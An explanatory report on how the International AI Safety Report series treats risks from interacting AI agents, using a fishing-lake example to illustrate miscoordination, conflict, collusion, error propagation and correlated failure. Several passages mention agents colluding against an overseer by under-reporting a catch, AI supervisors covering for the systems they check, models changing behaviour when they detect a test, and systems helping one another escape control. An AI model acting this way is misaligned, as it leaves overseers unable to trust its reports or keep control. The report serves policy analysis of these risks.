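# How the International AI Safety Report covers risks from interacting AI agents

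## The report series and the risks that arise between AI agents

The International AI Safety Report is a series of scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. Its writers review published research to inform governments about what such AI can do, what harm it might cause and how people can limit that harm.

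Companies increasingly deploy general-purpose AI as AI agents, which are systems that plan, use tools and act towards a goal with little or no human oversight. Two or more agents that interact form a multi-agent system. Some harms in these systems come from how the agents affect one another, and no agent would cause them alone. This report examines how the International AI Safety Report series has treated these risks since its first full edition in January 2025.

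### Origin and editions

The series began at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-nine countries, including the United States and China, agreed to support a report on the state of the science, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead it. Under the founding statement, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the report would summarise existing research rather than produce new material, and it would make no policy recommendations.

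An interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), followed in May 2024, in time for the next summit, in Seoul. It had 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), had 96 and came out on 29 January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Work on the text had ended on 5 December 2024, and in the eight weeks between, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, that far exceeded earlier results. The report therefore opens with a note warning readers that AI had gained capabilities since the text was finished.

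Because of that lag, shorter reports called key updates cover recent developments between full editions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* that the field moves too fast for one publication a year. The first update, dated 15 October 2025 in PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), covers capabilities and what they imply for risks. The second, dated 25 November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update*).

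The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026, ahead of a summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and on evidence published before December 2025. They narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The countries listed in the 2026 edition do not include the United States, which had a Commerce Department official on the advisory panel for the 2025 edition.

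### Who writes it and who reviews it

When the British government published the rules for the first report in February 2024, it cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, as a model. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the Chair the final decision on the scope, writers and wording.

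The Chair appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers, established researchers who guide and comment on the work. For the 2025 edition, 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) each nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback but has no veto. If the panel's members cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK provides the secretariat, and the UK government (2025) committed to keep doing so until the series has a long-term international home.

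A team of more than 30 people, with Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers, drafted the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, the senior advisers, civil society organisations and companies whose products the report assesses, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers and the Chair, Yoshua Bengio, took up comments where they thought it appropriate. They therefore decide how much space each risk receives, and governments and companies can only request changes.

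The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed if its quality is high. This rule matters particularly for a young subject like interacting agents, because much of the research first appears in technical reports and preprints, and a stricter rule would have excluded it.

### The evidence dilemma and the three classes of risk

Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around what they call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects on society takes time to collect and assess. Governments that act early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. The report therefore sets out what researchers know as concretely as possible and labels questions on which research is missing or weak as evidence gaps. The United Nations' own scientific panel on AI, which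 Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, described nearly the same problem in its preliminary report of July 2026. According to the panel's press release, as quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear.

Interacting agents are a hard case of this dilemma because records of real accidents can hardly exist before the systems do. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that researchers had neglected these risks partly because groups of advanced agents were still relatively rare, and partly because even a single agent presents many unsolved problems.

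Since its interim edition, the International AI Safety Report has sorted risks into three classes. Malicious use is the use of AI to cause harm, such as through fraud, cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the AI itself, from false medical advice to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI. In January 2025 this class covered labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. In 2026 it covered only labour markets and human autonomy.

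"Systemic risk" has several meanings. In a footnote to the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models. In finance, it usually means the risk that one institution's failure spreads to others. This meaning is closest to what can happen among agents, but it is the only one of the three that the footnote does not mention. The 2026 edition's main passage on interacting agents appears under malfunctions, not systemic risks.

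### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Three weeks after the first full edition, Hammond and colleagues published a paper for the Cooperative AI Foundation that classifies the main failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal and cooperation is wanted, but they fail to act together. Conflict occurs when cooperation is wanted but the agents' goals differ, and they end up worse off than they needed to be. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, whatever the agents' goals.

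A small example can produce all three. Two fishing agents, A and B, share a lake of 12 fish for two seasons. The fish left after the first season increase by half before the second, up to the lake's limit of 12. In the second season the agents catch everything and split it equally. The best plan is to take 4 fish between them in the first season. The remaining 8 then grow back to 12, for a total catch of 16. Taking more than 4 leaves too few fish to refill the lake, and taking fewer gives up fish that the lake would have replaced.

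Suppose one owner runs both boats and gives both agents the same goal, the largest total catch. A single boat can take the 4 fish, so the agents only need to settle which one goes out, but they cannot talk. A has learned that the larger boat goes, while B has learned that the boat nearer the fish goes. Either rule works if both agents follow it. If A has the larger boat and B is nearer, both go out and take 4 each. The remaining 4 fish grow to 6, and the total is 14. If B has the larger boat and A is nearer, both stay in port and the total is 12. Both cases are miscoordination, which requires the agents to share a goal in the strict sense that they rank every outcome in the same order. Two agents that each want to win the same prize do not share a goal in this sense, because each ranks its own win first.

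Now the boats have separate owners, and each owner wants the largest catch for their own boat. In the first season, each agent takes either 2 or 6 fish.

| First season | A's catch over both seasons | B's catch over both seasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take 2 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A takes 6, B takes 2 | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| A takes 2, B takes 6 | 5 | 9 | 14 |
| Both take 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Whatever B does, A gains a fish by taking 6. It gets 9 instead of 8 if B holds back, and 6 instead of 5 if B does not. The same goes for B, so both take 6, the lake is empty after one season, and each agent has 6 fish where it could have had 8. Hammond and colleagues call this conflict, which they define as any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. The unequal outcomes in the table are unfair but are not conflict in this sense, because any change would leave the agent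 with 9 fish worse off. Each agent here does exactly what its owner wants, which is why Hammond and colleagues argue that aligning every agent with its own user cannot by itself prevent conflict. Over many seasons a conflict may also escalate, meaning that each response provokes a stronger one, as when A answers B's 3 fish by taking 4 and B then takes 5.

To illustrate collusion, suppose the owners have found a way to enforce restraint. The second season opens with 12 fish, and each agent lands 6 to sell in a village. Fish sell for 2 coins each if 12 reach the market, 3 if 10 do, and 4 if 8 do. Agents that compete sell all their fish and earn 12 coins each. If each throws 2 fish back, each earns 16. The same restraint that saved the lake now leaves the villagers paying 32 coins for 8 fish instead of 24 for 12. Either agent could earn 18 by selling all 6 while the other held back, so the arrangement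 lasts only while both keep to it. Collusion can also arise without anyone ordering it, since a pricing system may learn that it is profitable. Agents can collude against an overseer too. If B had the job of counting A's catch and reported too few fish, the two would be colluding against whoever relied on the count.

Collusion between AI agents fits poorly into the report's three classes of risk, because from the owners' point of view nothing has malfunctioned and no one set out to misuse anything.

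Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating, except where decisions take a split second or communication takes too many resources. Conflict and collusion may get worse with more capable agents, because they result from the agents' goals. Error propagation and correlated failure fall outside the two questions and can happen whatever the agents' goals are. In error propagation, one agent's mistake passes to others, which build on it. In correlated failure, several agents fail in the same way because they share a model, data or tools.

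### Why a test of each agent alone can miss all three

Developers have mostly built and tested AI systems one at a time, so the Cooperative AI Foundation calls for new methods in *New Report*, its summary of the work. In the lake example, if A fishes alone for two seasons, it catches 4 fish, lets the lake refill and catches 12 more, for the best possible total of 16. A's rule about larger boats never applies, since there is no other boat. An agent that cares only about its own catch behaves just as well, because every fish it spares is one it will catch later, so the selfish agent and the cooperative one get the same perfect score. In a market test with a fixed price of 2 coins, a lone agent sells all 6 fish, because throwing any back would only lose money. A test with one agent can't reveal the faults in either case, because they lie in how each agent responds to the other.

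Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment of this kind with language models that direct cars. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations (5%), while the specialised pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%). Each specialised model had learned a rule that works on the roads of one country, so testing it there would not have revealed the problem. The experimenters chose two rules that clash, and the models are old, so the result shows that competent agents can fail together but is only weak evidence of how often they do so in practice.

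Testing agents together is hard, partly because there are so many possible combinations. Ten different agents make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, not counting larger groups. A developer also may not know which other companies' agents its own will meet, and agents that adapt to one another may behave differently a month after a test. For these reasons, Hammond and colleagues ask for open-ended simulations of many agents as well as direct tests, and for studies of how well each predicts what happens in real deployments.

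## What the January 2025 report and its two key updates say

Bengio's January 2025 report contains experimental findings on agents that help one another, but its executive summary has only one general clause on the harm agents might cause by interacting. In October 2025, the *First Key Update* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence about coordination between agents. Six weeks later, the *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described ways to identify an agent and trace what it has done.

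Searching the January report only for the names of the failure modes can miss relevant passages, because the text was finished over two months before Hammond and colleagues published their classification. A search for "interaction" returns passages about proteins, users and software. In the section on biological weapons, "agent" usually means a germ or a poison, according to a note there, and in the section on bias, "conflict" refers to competing values and aims. The relevant passages use words such as "delegate", "copies", "teams" and "advising".

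### Passages in the January 2025 report

The table labels a claim a finding if it is worded as established, and a possibility if it is worded as something that may happen.

| Place | Claim | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Executive summary, on agents | Interactions between AI systems may create complex new risks | Possibility |
| Executive summary, on market concentration | A fault in one widely used system could disrupt many organisations at once | Possibility |
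| Definition of an AI agent in 1.2, 1.3, 2.1.2, 2.1.4 and 2.2.3 | An agent may delegate tasks to other agents | Definition |
| 1.1 and 1.3.4, on how developers build AI | AI systems help to train and check other AI systems | Finding |
| 1.2, on improvements after training | A model can split up a task and hand the steps to copies of itself | Finding |
| 1.3.1, on recent trends | Researchers use several copies of a model together for new tasks | Finding |
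| 2.1.3, on cyberattacks | Teams of agents can find unknown software flaws, and models can advise one another | Finding |
| 2.2.3, on loss of control | One or more AI systems may come to operate outside anyone's control | Possibility |

The report labels none of these as an evidence gap. Its list of gaps on current capabilities (1.2) includes the need for an up-to-date index of what AI can do, tests that give the same results on new data, and a standard measure of how much AI helps people. Its list on cyberattacks (2.1.3) includes the need for research on attackers who work with AI, but not on AI systems that work with each other, although the same section describes such systems.

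Bengio's interim report of May 2024, which serves as a baseline, has no heading on agents in its table of contents. The nearest headings cover faulty products (4.2.1), loss of control (4.2.3), market concentration and single points of failure (4.3.3), and technical factors that affect several risks at once (4.4.1). Headings are only a rough guide to content, but the January report also has notes on what had changed since May 2024. These include the use of several copies of a model together and the teams of agents that find software flaws, so the report presents both as recent developments.

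### The clause on risk

In the executive summary, Bengio lists challenges that agents may bring: users might not know what their own agents are doing, agents might operate outside anyone's control, and attackers might hijack them. The list ends with "the potential for AI-to-AI interactions to create complex new risks".

Unlike the rest of the list, this item does not describe anything going wrong. It could cover miscoordination, conflict, collusion or error propagation, which call for different responses. For example, shared conventions can prevent miscoordination, as when every car pulls over to the same side for an ambulance, but a shared convention about prices helps sellers collude. A government official who reads the summary can't tell which problem to prepare for.

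The list appears in the summary's part on risk management as one of the technical reasons why managing AI is hard. The part on risks has no entry for interacting agents in any of its three classes. According to the sentence after the list, methods for managing risks from agents are only beginning to emerge. This is the closest the summary comes to identifying an evidence gap on interacting agents, though that sentence covers all risks from agents.

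The summary also covers the limits of spot checks, in which evaluators observe how an AI system behaves in a set of specific situations. Evaluators mostly rely on these checks, which often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world. One difference, which the summary does not mention, is the presence of other agents, as in the example of the fishing agent that behaves perfectly when alone on the lake.

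### Agents that work together

A model becomes an agent when developers add software, known as scaffolding, that lets it plan and use tools. In section 1.2, the International AI Safety Report describes scaffolding that helps a model break a large task into steps and delegate each step to a copy of itself. A model asked to build an online shop might give one copy the product pages, another the payment system and another the testing. The copies all work for the same user, so they have no rival owners with clashing interests. They can still miscoordinate, for instance by storing the same customer's address in different formats, and they can pass on mistakes.

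The same section cites two studies on how mistakes accumulate within a single model. They found that as problems grew longer, the errors of 2024 models increased faster than a constant error rate per step would imply. At a constant rate of 2%, for example, regardless of what came before, a model would complete 20 steps without an error 67% of the time (0.98^20) and 40 steps 45% of the time.

Delegation could reduce the growing error rate or make it worse. A fresh copy of the model might notice an earlier mistake, or it might accept the mistake and build on it (error propagation). Section 1.2 discusses delegation and the growing error rate separately, but not what happens when a model delegates a long task.

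Section 2.1.3 has the most concrete evidence of cooperation between agents. Teams of agents found zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that the developers have not yet discovered or repaired, though not highly complicated ones. In another comparison, OpenAI's o1-mini advised GPT-4o, and one copy of o1-preview advised another. These pairs performed about as well as people given around 35 minutes per task, but Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the same level without an adviser. Bengio still considers this kind of advice increasingly useful for tasks like cyberattacks, which take many steps and leave little room for error.

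In these examples, the danger comes from agents that cooperate well for a user with bad intentions. The same cooperation could help a defender find and repair the flaws first. Bengio therefore discusses this cooperation under malicious use, as something that makes attackers more capable, rather than as a way for a multi-agent system to fail.

Developers also use AI systems to supervise other AI systems. Sections 1.1 and 1.3.4 describe models that help to fine-tune other models and give feedback that people used to give. In section 2.2.3, Bengio suggests that some kinds of AI progress could support the oversight of other AI systems, and he cites evidence that AI already helps people to give feedback faster or more accurately. None of these passages mentions that the supervising system might collude with the system it is meant to check by covering for it, as the fishing agent does when it under-reports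 its neighbour's catch.

### Reliability and loss of control

Section 2.2.1, on reliability, would be the natural place to cover miscoordination and error propagation, since in both cases AI fails without anyone intending harm. The section lists three types of reliability problem. A system may make up information, such as a court case that never took place, fail at common-sense reasoning, including basic arithmetic, or lack relevant or current knowledge and so give wrong medical information. Each example involves one system and the people who rely on its output.

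According to the section, such problems come mainly from AI's technical limits and people's misconceptions about what it can do. Neither cause fits the driving agents in Hammond and colleagues' experiment very well, because the trouble there came from combining two competent agents.

The section comes close to discussing interacting agents in one place, where Bengio notes that some reliability problems appear only in real use, so tests before release can't find them. His example is a system that relies on outdated information, but a system that meets an unfamiliar agent would be an equally good one. He suggests that developers and researchers could build shared tests and keep updating them. These tests might reveal problems between agents if they included several agents at once, but the section does not propose this.

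From the executive summary to the end of the section on bias (2.2.2), the report does not describe agents that miscoordinate, leave one another worse off, collude or spread one another's mistakes. Of the risks from interacting agents, only correlated failure appears there, in the summary's passage on market concentration.

Loss of control (2.2.3) is the only malfunction that the January 2025 report defines as possibly involving several AI systems. The definition refers to "one or more" systems but doesn't specify how they relate to one another. It would cover two systems that escape control separately, without communicating, as well as two that help each other escape.

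The January 2025 International AI Safety Report divides loss-of-control scenarios into passive and active ones. In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI and stop overseeing them, either because they trust the AI too much or because its decisions are too fast, complex or opaque to follow. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, either because someone designed them to or because of an unintended fault. The description of passive loss of control covers only the decisions of AI systems, not the effects of their interactions. However, a market full of agents that react to one another within milliseconds could also become too fast and complex to follow, even if a person could understand each agent's decisions separately.

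The section also has a table of ten capabilities that could, in some combinations, allow AI to undermine control. Three of them involve other AI systems: delegating tasks, making copies or variants of the original agent, and developing new AI systems. In each case the other systems work for the original agent or come from it. The table has no entry for bargaining or colluding with an agent that belongs to someone else. It does include "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others believe and want, but the definition covers only the beliefs and motives of people.

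### Shared dependence on a few models

Section 2.3.3 covers market concentration and single points of failure, which are parts whose failure can bring down the many others that depend on them. In the executive summary, Bengio states that a small number of companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI. He argues that if organisations in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare all rely on a few AI systems, a bug or security flaw in one system could cause failures in many places at once.

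This is correlated failure. For example, suppose ten hospitals each use an AI system that has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is one in a hundred billion billion. If the hospitals all use the same system and it fails everywhere at once, the chance is one in a hundred. The average is one failure every ten days across the hospitals in both cases. But a hospital whose system fails alone can send its patients to the other nine, which it can't do when all ten fail together.

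This can happen even if the hospitals' systems never communicate. They don't have to be agents either, since a chatbot that only answers doctors' questions could fail in the same way at every hospital. Error propagation, by contrast, requires a connection between systems, such as when a hospital's agent sends the wrong dose to a pharmacy's agent, which then orders drugs based on it.

The remedies differ too. Cutting the connection between the hospital and the pharmacy stops the wrong dose from spreading but doesn't fix a bug they share. Buying their AI from different companies makes them less likely to share a bug, but the wrong dose can still spread.

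Using different models can also make miscoordination more likely. In the driving experiment, two models trained on clashing rules blocked the emergency vehicle far more often than copies of the same model did. A government that encouraged companies to use many different models might reduce the risk that the models all fail at once, but it might still have to find a way to get them to work together.

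The risks from sharing a model and from interacting can also reinforce each other. An agent is less likely to notice a mistake it receives from another agent if both run on the same model and have the same blind spot. Assessors would therefore need to know both which agents share a model and which exchange information. The executive summary's argument about single points of failure covers only shared models.

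### The First Key Update

The First Key Update reports that by October 2025 agents had begun to plan and complete longer tasks, though not always reliably, whereas a year earlier they could manage only small tasks in limited demonstrations. On one set of software and reasoning tasks, the length of task the best AI could complete half the time rose from 18 minutes to over two hours, measured by how long a person would need.

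The sentence on coordination appears in this account of progress. Bengio and colleagues write that researchers had proposed methods that would allow agents to divide goals into smaller tasks, coordinate with several other agents and remember more during long projects. They present coordination as a new ability that agents might gain. The update's definition of an agent still includes delegating tasks to other agents.

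Some of the evidence elsewhere in the update comes from research on several agents working together, but only the reference list shows this. Bengio and colleagues cite two such sources for the claim that AI can build working apps and fix bugs. One is a review by He, Treude and Lo of multi-agent systems in software engineering, and the other is ChatDev, in which agents with different roles discuss and write a program together. A sentence about AI systems that help scientists design experiments cites the Virtual Lab, a team of AI agents that designed nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against the virus that causes Covid-19.

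The update's section on risks covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, the labour market, and the monitoring and control of AI systems. It does not discuss interaction between agents in any of these areas. In the passage on cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues call people working with AI the main near-term threat, because AI still had significant weaknesses when attempting a full attack alone. When they discuss poor results on office tasks, they mention that AI systems cannot adapt to ongoing relationships with colleagues as people can, which is a coordination problem between AI and people rather than between agents.

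The passage on monitoring describes models that detect a test and change their behaviour, which makes it harder to predict what they will do once deployed. Interaction between agents can cause the same difficulty without any deception, as when the selfish fishing agent passes its test without detecting that it is being tested.

Bengio and colleagues covered only risks with significant new evidence since late 2024, so leaving out interacting agents does not mean that they considered the risk small. Hammond and colleagues' paper had been available for eight months by then, but it mainly classifies possible failures, and writers looking for new measurements could reasonably have prioritized other subjects.

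### The Second Key Update

The Second Key Update is about safeguards and says more about agents. It covers methods that developers can use when training a model, when building it into a product and after releasing it. It notes that agents are hard to oversee because they can act quickly and in complicated environments. But it describes safeguards for one AI system at a time and does not consider how well they would work when agents interact.

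A diagram of monitoring methods shows a user's question going into an AI system and a response coming out. Filters check both for harmful content, and other monitors can examine the model's reasoning and internal computations. Between interacting agents, one agent's response becomes the next agent's input, and a message can look harmless while contributing to harm. When the fishing agents collude to raise prices, each offers the villagers four fish at 4 coins apiece. A filter for dangerous requests or explicit content would flag neither offer.

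Some developers require users to confirm an agent's plan before it acts. This can stop an agent from doing something its user does not want, but it does not prevent conflicts between agents that are each doing what their users want. On the lake, both owners would approve a plan to take 6 fish, and the lake would be empty after one season.

The update's passage on accountability comes closer to the problems of multi-agent systems. Bengio and colleagues point out that agents can now make purchases, send emails and run code. If an agent causes harm, investigators need to know which system was responsible and on whose authority it acted. Researchers have proposed three ways to help:

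- secure digital identities for agents, which others can verify and audit
- a separate identifier for each instance of an AI system, so that investigators can distinguish between two conversations with the same model
- explicit permissions from users, together with a record of what the agent did.

Bengio and colleagues say it is too early to tell whether these methods will work at scale. They mention the costs, the difficulty of fitting them into existing systems, and the risk that someone will tamper with the methods or bypass them.

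These tools would be useful for some failures between agents. If a wrong dose passed from a hospital's agent to a pharmacy's agent and on to a supplier's, investigators could follow the records back to the agent that made the mistake. The tools would be less useful for miscoordination and conflict. In the lake example, the records would show two agents that each took 6 fish with their owners' permission. There is no good answer to which agent was responsible, because either catch would have been harmless if the other agent had stayed in port. Collusion falls in between. Records of messages could reveal an agreement, but two pricing systems may learn to keep prices high without sending any messages.

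Researchers are developing ways to tell whether one model is a modified version of another, even if the developer left no mark in it. Bengio and colleagues present these methods as a way to trace how people use or misuse a model. The methods could also help with correlated failure by showing how many apparently different agents in a market come from a single model and may therefore share its faults.

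As in the First Key Update, some research on multiple agents appears only in the references. Bengio and colleagues cite two sources for a trade-off between safety and usefulness, one of which is *Multi-Agent Security Tax* by Peigné and colleagues. That paper concerns a more specific trade-off, between making a group of agents secure and keeping them able to collaborate. The update's own example is a single AI system whose coding skills are valuable for legitimate work but could also help with cyberattacks. The word "coordination" appears elsewhere in the update, but it refers to the difficulty of aligning different companies' safety policies.

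At least 12 companies had published or announced such policies, called Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, by the time of the update. They focus mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on cyberattacks, and on AI that acts autonomously. They commonly include capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger protection. The January report's evidence on cyberattacks suggests that testing one model alone may underestimate what a team of models could do. If models can do better with advice from other models, a model could stay below a threshold that the team would cross. Companies could also test teams, but the update's list of common elements mentions only evaluations of models.

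## What the 2026 edition says about interacting agents

In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues replace the general clause on AI-to-AI interactions with specific failures, namely miscoordination, conflict and unwanted collusion between agents. They also warn that one agent's mistakes can spread to others. Most of this is in section 2.2.1, "Reliability challenges". The January 2025 version of that section gave examples only of single systems and the people who rely on them. The 2026 executive summary, however, no longer mentions interaction between AI systems.

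### The passages on reliability

Section 2.2.1 comes back to interacting agents several times and names different failures each time.

| Passage in 2.2.1 | Miscoordination | Conflict | Collusion | Error propagation | Correlated failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key information (main points at the start) | | | | Yes | |
| Opening paragraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | | |
| Table of reliability problems | Yes | Yes | | | |
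| Paragraph on multi-agent systems | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| Evidence gaps | | | Yes | | Yes |

None of these passages names all five failures. Collusion is missing from both the table of examples and the only paragraph with multi-agent systems in its heading, so someone who read only those two parts would not learn that it is a concern.

The last of the five rows in the 2026 edition's table of reliability problems covers miscoordination and conflict in multi-agent systems. Its only example is of agents mismanaging a shared resource because their individual incentives clash with the welfare of the group. This illustrates conflict, so the table has no example of miscoordination.

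Bengio and colleagues sound more confident in some places than in others. In the key information, they write without qualification that errors "can propagate and amplify through agent interactions", and the table's caption describes the problems it lists as "documented". But in the paragraph on multi-agent systems, they say there is still little empirical evidence of such failures in deployed systems, and that the risks may grow as these systems become more common. These statements are compatible if the documentation comes from experiments, but someone who reads only the key information will miss the caveat about deployed systems.

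The 2026 edition also lists collusion and correlated failure among the section's evidence gaps. The January 2025 edition did not label any of its passages on AI systems working together as evidence gaps. Researchers have long studied multi-agent systems, but mostly in conventional software and earlier forms of AI. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear how far those results apply to agents built on large language models.

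The section's deployment figures do not fill this gap. They come from a December 2024 survey of 67 deployed agents, which the edition presents by release date and area of use. It does not report how many of them work with other agents, so there is no baseline for measuring the growth it predicts.

### A lead agent and its subagents

The paragraph on multi-agent systems describes a system that reviews research literature. A lead agent splits the user's question into parts and gives each part to a specialised subagent. The subagents work at the same time, which makes the review more efficient. In January 2025, Bengio described a similar arrangement, in which a model improves performance by handing steps to copies of itself. The 2026 edition also uses its example to show how mistakes can spread.

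Suppose a user asks whether schools should ban phones. One subagent looks into test results, another into bullying and a third into how schools enforce the bans. The first subagent misreads a study and reports that scores rose by 6% instead of 0.6%. The lead agent doesn't open the study, so it puts the wrong figure in the review. It might also send the subagents back to find out why the effect is so large, and the mistake would then shape the next round of research. The report's paragraph does not explain how an error could "amplify", but this is one way.

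More subagents mean more opportunities for a mistake. If each subagent has a 5% chance of making a serious error, and the errors are independent, a review with three subagents has a 14% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.95^3). With ten subagents, the chance is 40%.

A second subagent could check each part by repeating the work. If its errors were independent of the first one's, both would get the same part wrong only 0.25% of the time. But as Bengio and colleagues point out, agents that share a base model or tools may fail in the same way. In the worst case, the second subagent repeats every mistake the first one makes, so the check catches none of them.

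Miscoordination could occur in this system too, for example if two subagents read the same papers and each assumes the other is covering the rest. Conflict is less likely because all the agents work for one user. The 2026 edition defines multi-agent systems more broadly, to include agents with individual goals, but the paragraph has no example of agents that work for different people.

### Conflict as a malfunction

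The 2026 edition places interacting agents under malfunctions, which the glossary defines as failures to operate as the developer or user intends. In section 2.2.1, Bengio and colleagues define reliability as the extent to which an AI system functions as its developer or user intends.

A literature review with a wrong figure fits these definitions, as does a pair of boats that both stay in port when their owner wants fish. But when two boats have separate owners and each takes 6 fish, both agents are doing what their owners intend, so neither has malfunctioned. One could treat the two boats as a single system, but its users want different things, so their intentions can't determine whether it works.

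Putting the subject here still makes some sense, because error propagation and miscoordination are reliability problems, and many companies that deploy agents will run all of them for a single purpose. Bengio and colleagues also say at the start of the chapter on risks that their categories overlap and don't cover every risk.

The placement has more effect on the choice of remedies. Most of the methods in section 2.2.1 make one system better at its own task. Developers can train a model on inputs that tend to make it fail, let it look up facts in a database, or test it in a restricted environment. Better facts would help with the literature review, but on the lake, an agent with a perfect count of the fish would still take 6, because that earns its owner the most.

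Monitoring is the main exception. The 2026 edition describes proposals to monitor how agents interact with tools and with one another, to help people oversee agents and analyse incidents. Researchers are still working on ways to collect this information automatically when several agents are involved.

The section also mentions new communication standards, including Google's Agent2Agent and Agent Payments protocols and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol. It presents them as recent developments and does not discuss how they affect the failures it names. Agents running one owner's fishing boats, for example, could use such standards to decide which boat goes out. Agents with separate owners could use them to promise to limit their catch, but each would still gain by breaking the promise. Agents selling fish could also use them to fix prices.

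On liability, the International AI Safety Report 2026 notes that it may be hard to identify when and how a failure occurred among several agents. Section 3.1 adds that responsibility for a single system may already be divided among the model's developer, the company that built an application with it, the company that deployed it and the user. If two agents come from different suppliers, there may be twice as many parties involved.

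### Loss of control

The definition of loss of control in section 2.2.2 still refers to "one or more" AI systems. The report also lists permission to communicate with other systems among the deployment features that could affect the risk. But it does not discuss AI systems that help one another escape control. It describes research in which some AI systems oversee others, without mentioning that the overseers might collude with the systems they oversee.

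The section covers active loss of control but not the passive kind, in which people stop overseeing AI. A footnote refers readers to section 2.3.2, on human autonomy, for a partial discussion of similar scenarios, but that section is mainly about how AI affects people's thinking, decisions and emotional lives. The 2026 edition therefore has no obvious place for a market of agents that react to one another too fast for anyone to follow.

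### The executive summary

The January 2025 executive summary had two passages on these risks, the clause on AI-to-AI interactions and the warning that many organisations might depend on the same few AI systems. The 2026 summary has no equivalent of either. Policymakers who read only the summaries would learn less about interacting agents from the second edition than from the first, even though the second edition's main text names more of the risks.

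The key information in section 2.2.1 includes three points about agents: they act autonomously, people have fewer chances to intervene, and errors can spread when several agents interact. Bengio and colleagues keep the first two in the executive summary but drop the third. The summary has one short entry for each risk section, and the entry on reliability also has to cover invented information, faulty code and bad advice. A separate section on interacting agents would probably have had its own entry in the summary.

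### The narrower scope and single points of failure

Bengio and colleagues limit the 2026 edition to frontier risks, which they call "emerging risks". They narrowed the scope after consultation, partly so that the series would complement the work of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI. According to a footnote, the new edition leaves out subjects that the 2025 edition covered, such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright.

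Interacting agents fit the new focus well, because AI systems have only recently become capable enough to carry out long tasks together. Dependence on a few models fits less well, because a chatbot used in many hospitals could fail in all of them at once even if it is not a frontier model. The January 2025 edition covered single points of failure alongside market concentration in a section on systemic risks. The 2026 edition lists them in section 3.1 as one of ten challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. The footnote does not mention this move, and the narrower scope is only a possible explanation.

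Section 3.1 repeats the argument that a fault in one model can affect every application that uses it. Bengio and colleagues also warn that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately developed models seem to process information in similar ways. Shared weaknesses would make using several suppliers a less effective safeguard. For example, ten hospitals might buy ten different models that all misread the same kind of scan.

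Repairing a model after deployment is also difficult, because changes disrupt the organisations that use it. The problem is worse for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Bengio and colleagues explain in section 3.4 that products built on such a model inherit its flaws, and that the developer can't guarantee users will install an update.

The move leaves readers with less guidance on single points of failure. Each risk section in the 2026 edition discusses evidence gaps, mitigations and challenges for policymakers, but single points of failure no longer get such a discussion. The passage also doesn't refer readers to section 2.2.1, which treats correlated failure as a problem between agents. A government that wanted to know whether agents in its hospitals might fail together would have to find both passages and connect them.

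### Passages elsewhere in the edition

The broadest statement about interaction is in section 3.5, on society's resilience to harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues write that risks may arise unpredictably as AI systems interact with people, institutions and other AI systems, and refer readers to section 2.2.1. This statement is the closest equivalent to the clause in the 2025 executive summary. They add that safeguards may become less dependable when models interact with other models and tools.

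The section also describes how a disruption can spread between connected systems. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but delays on roads and railways kept airline staff from getting to work, so flights remained delayed. Different organisations' agents could depend on one another in the same way. A pharmacy might repair its own agent and still be unable to fill prescriptions because a hospital's agent was sending the wrong doses.

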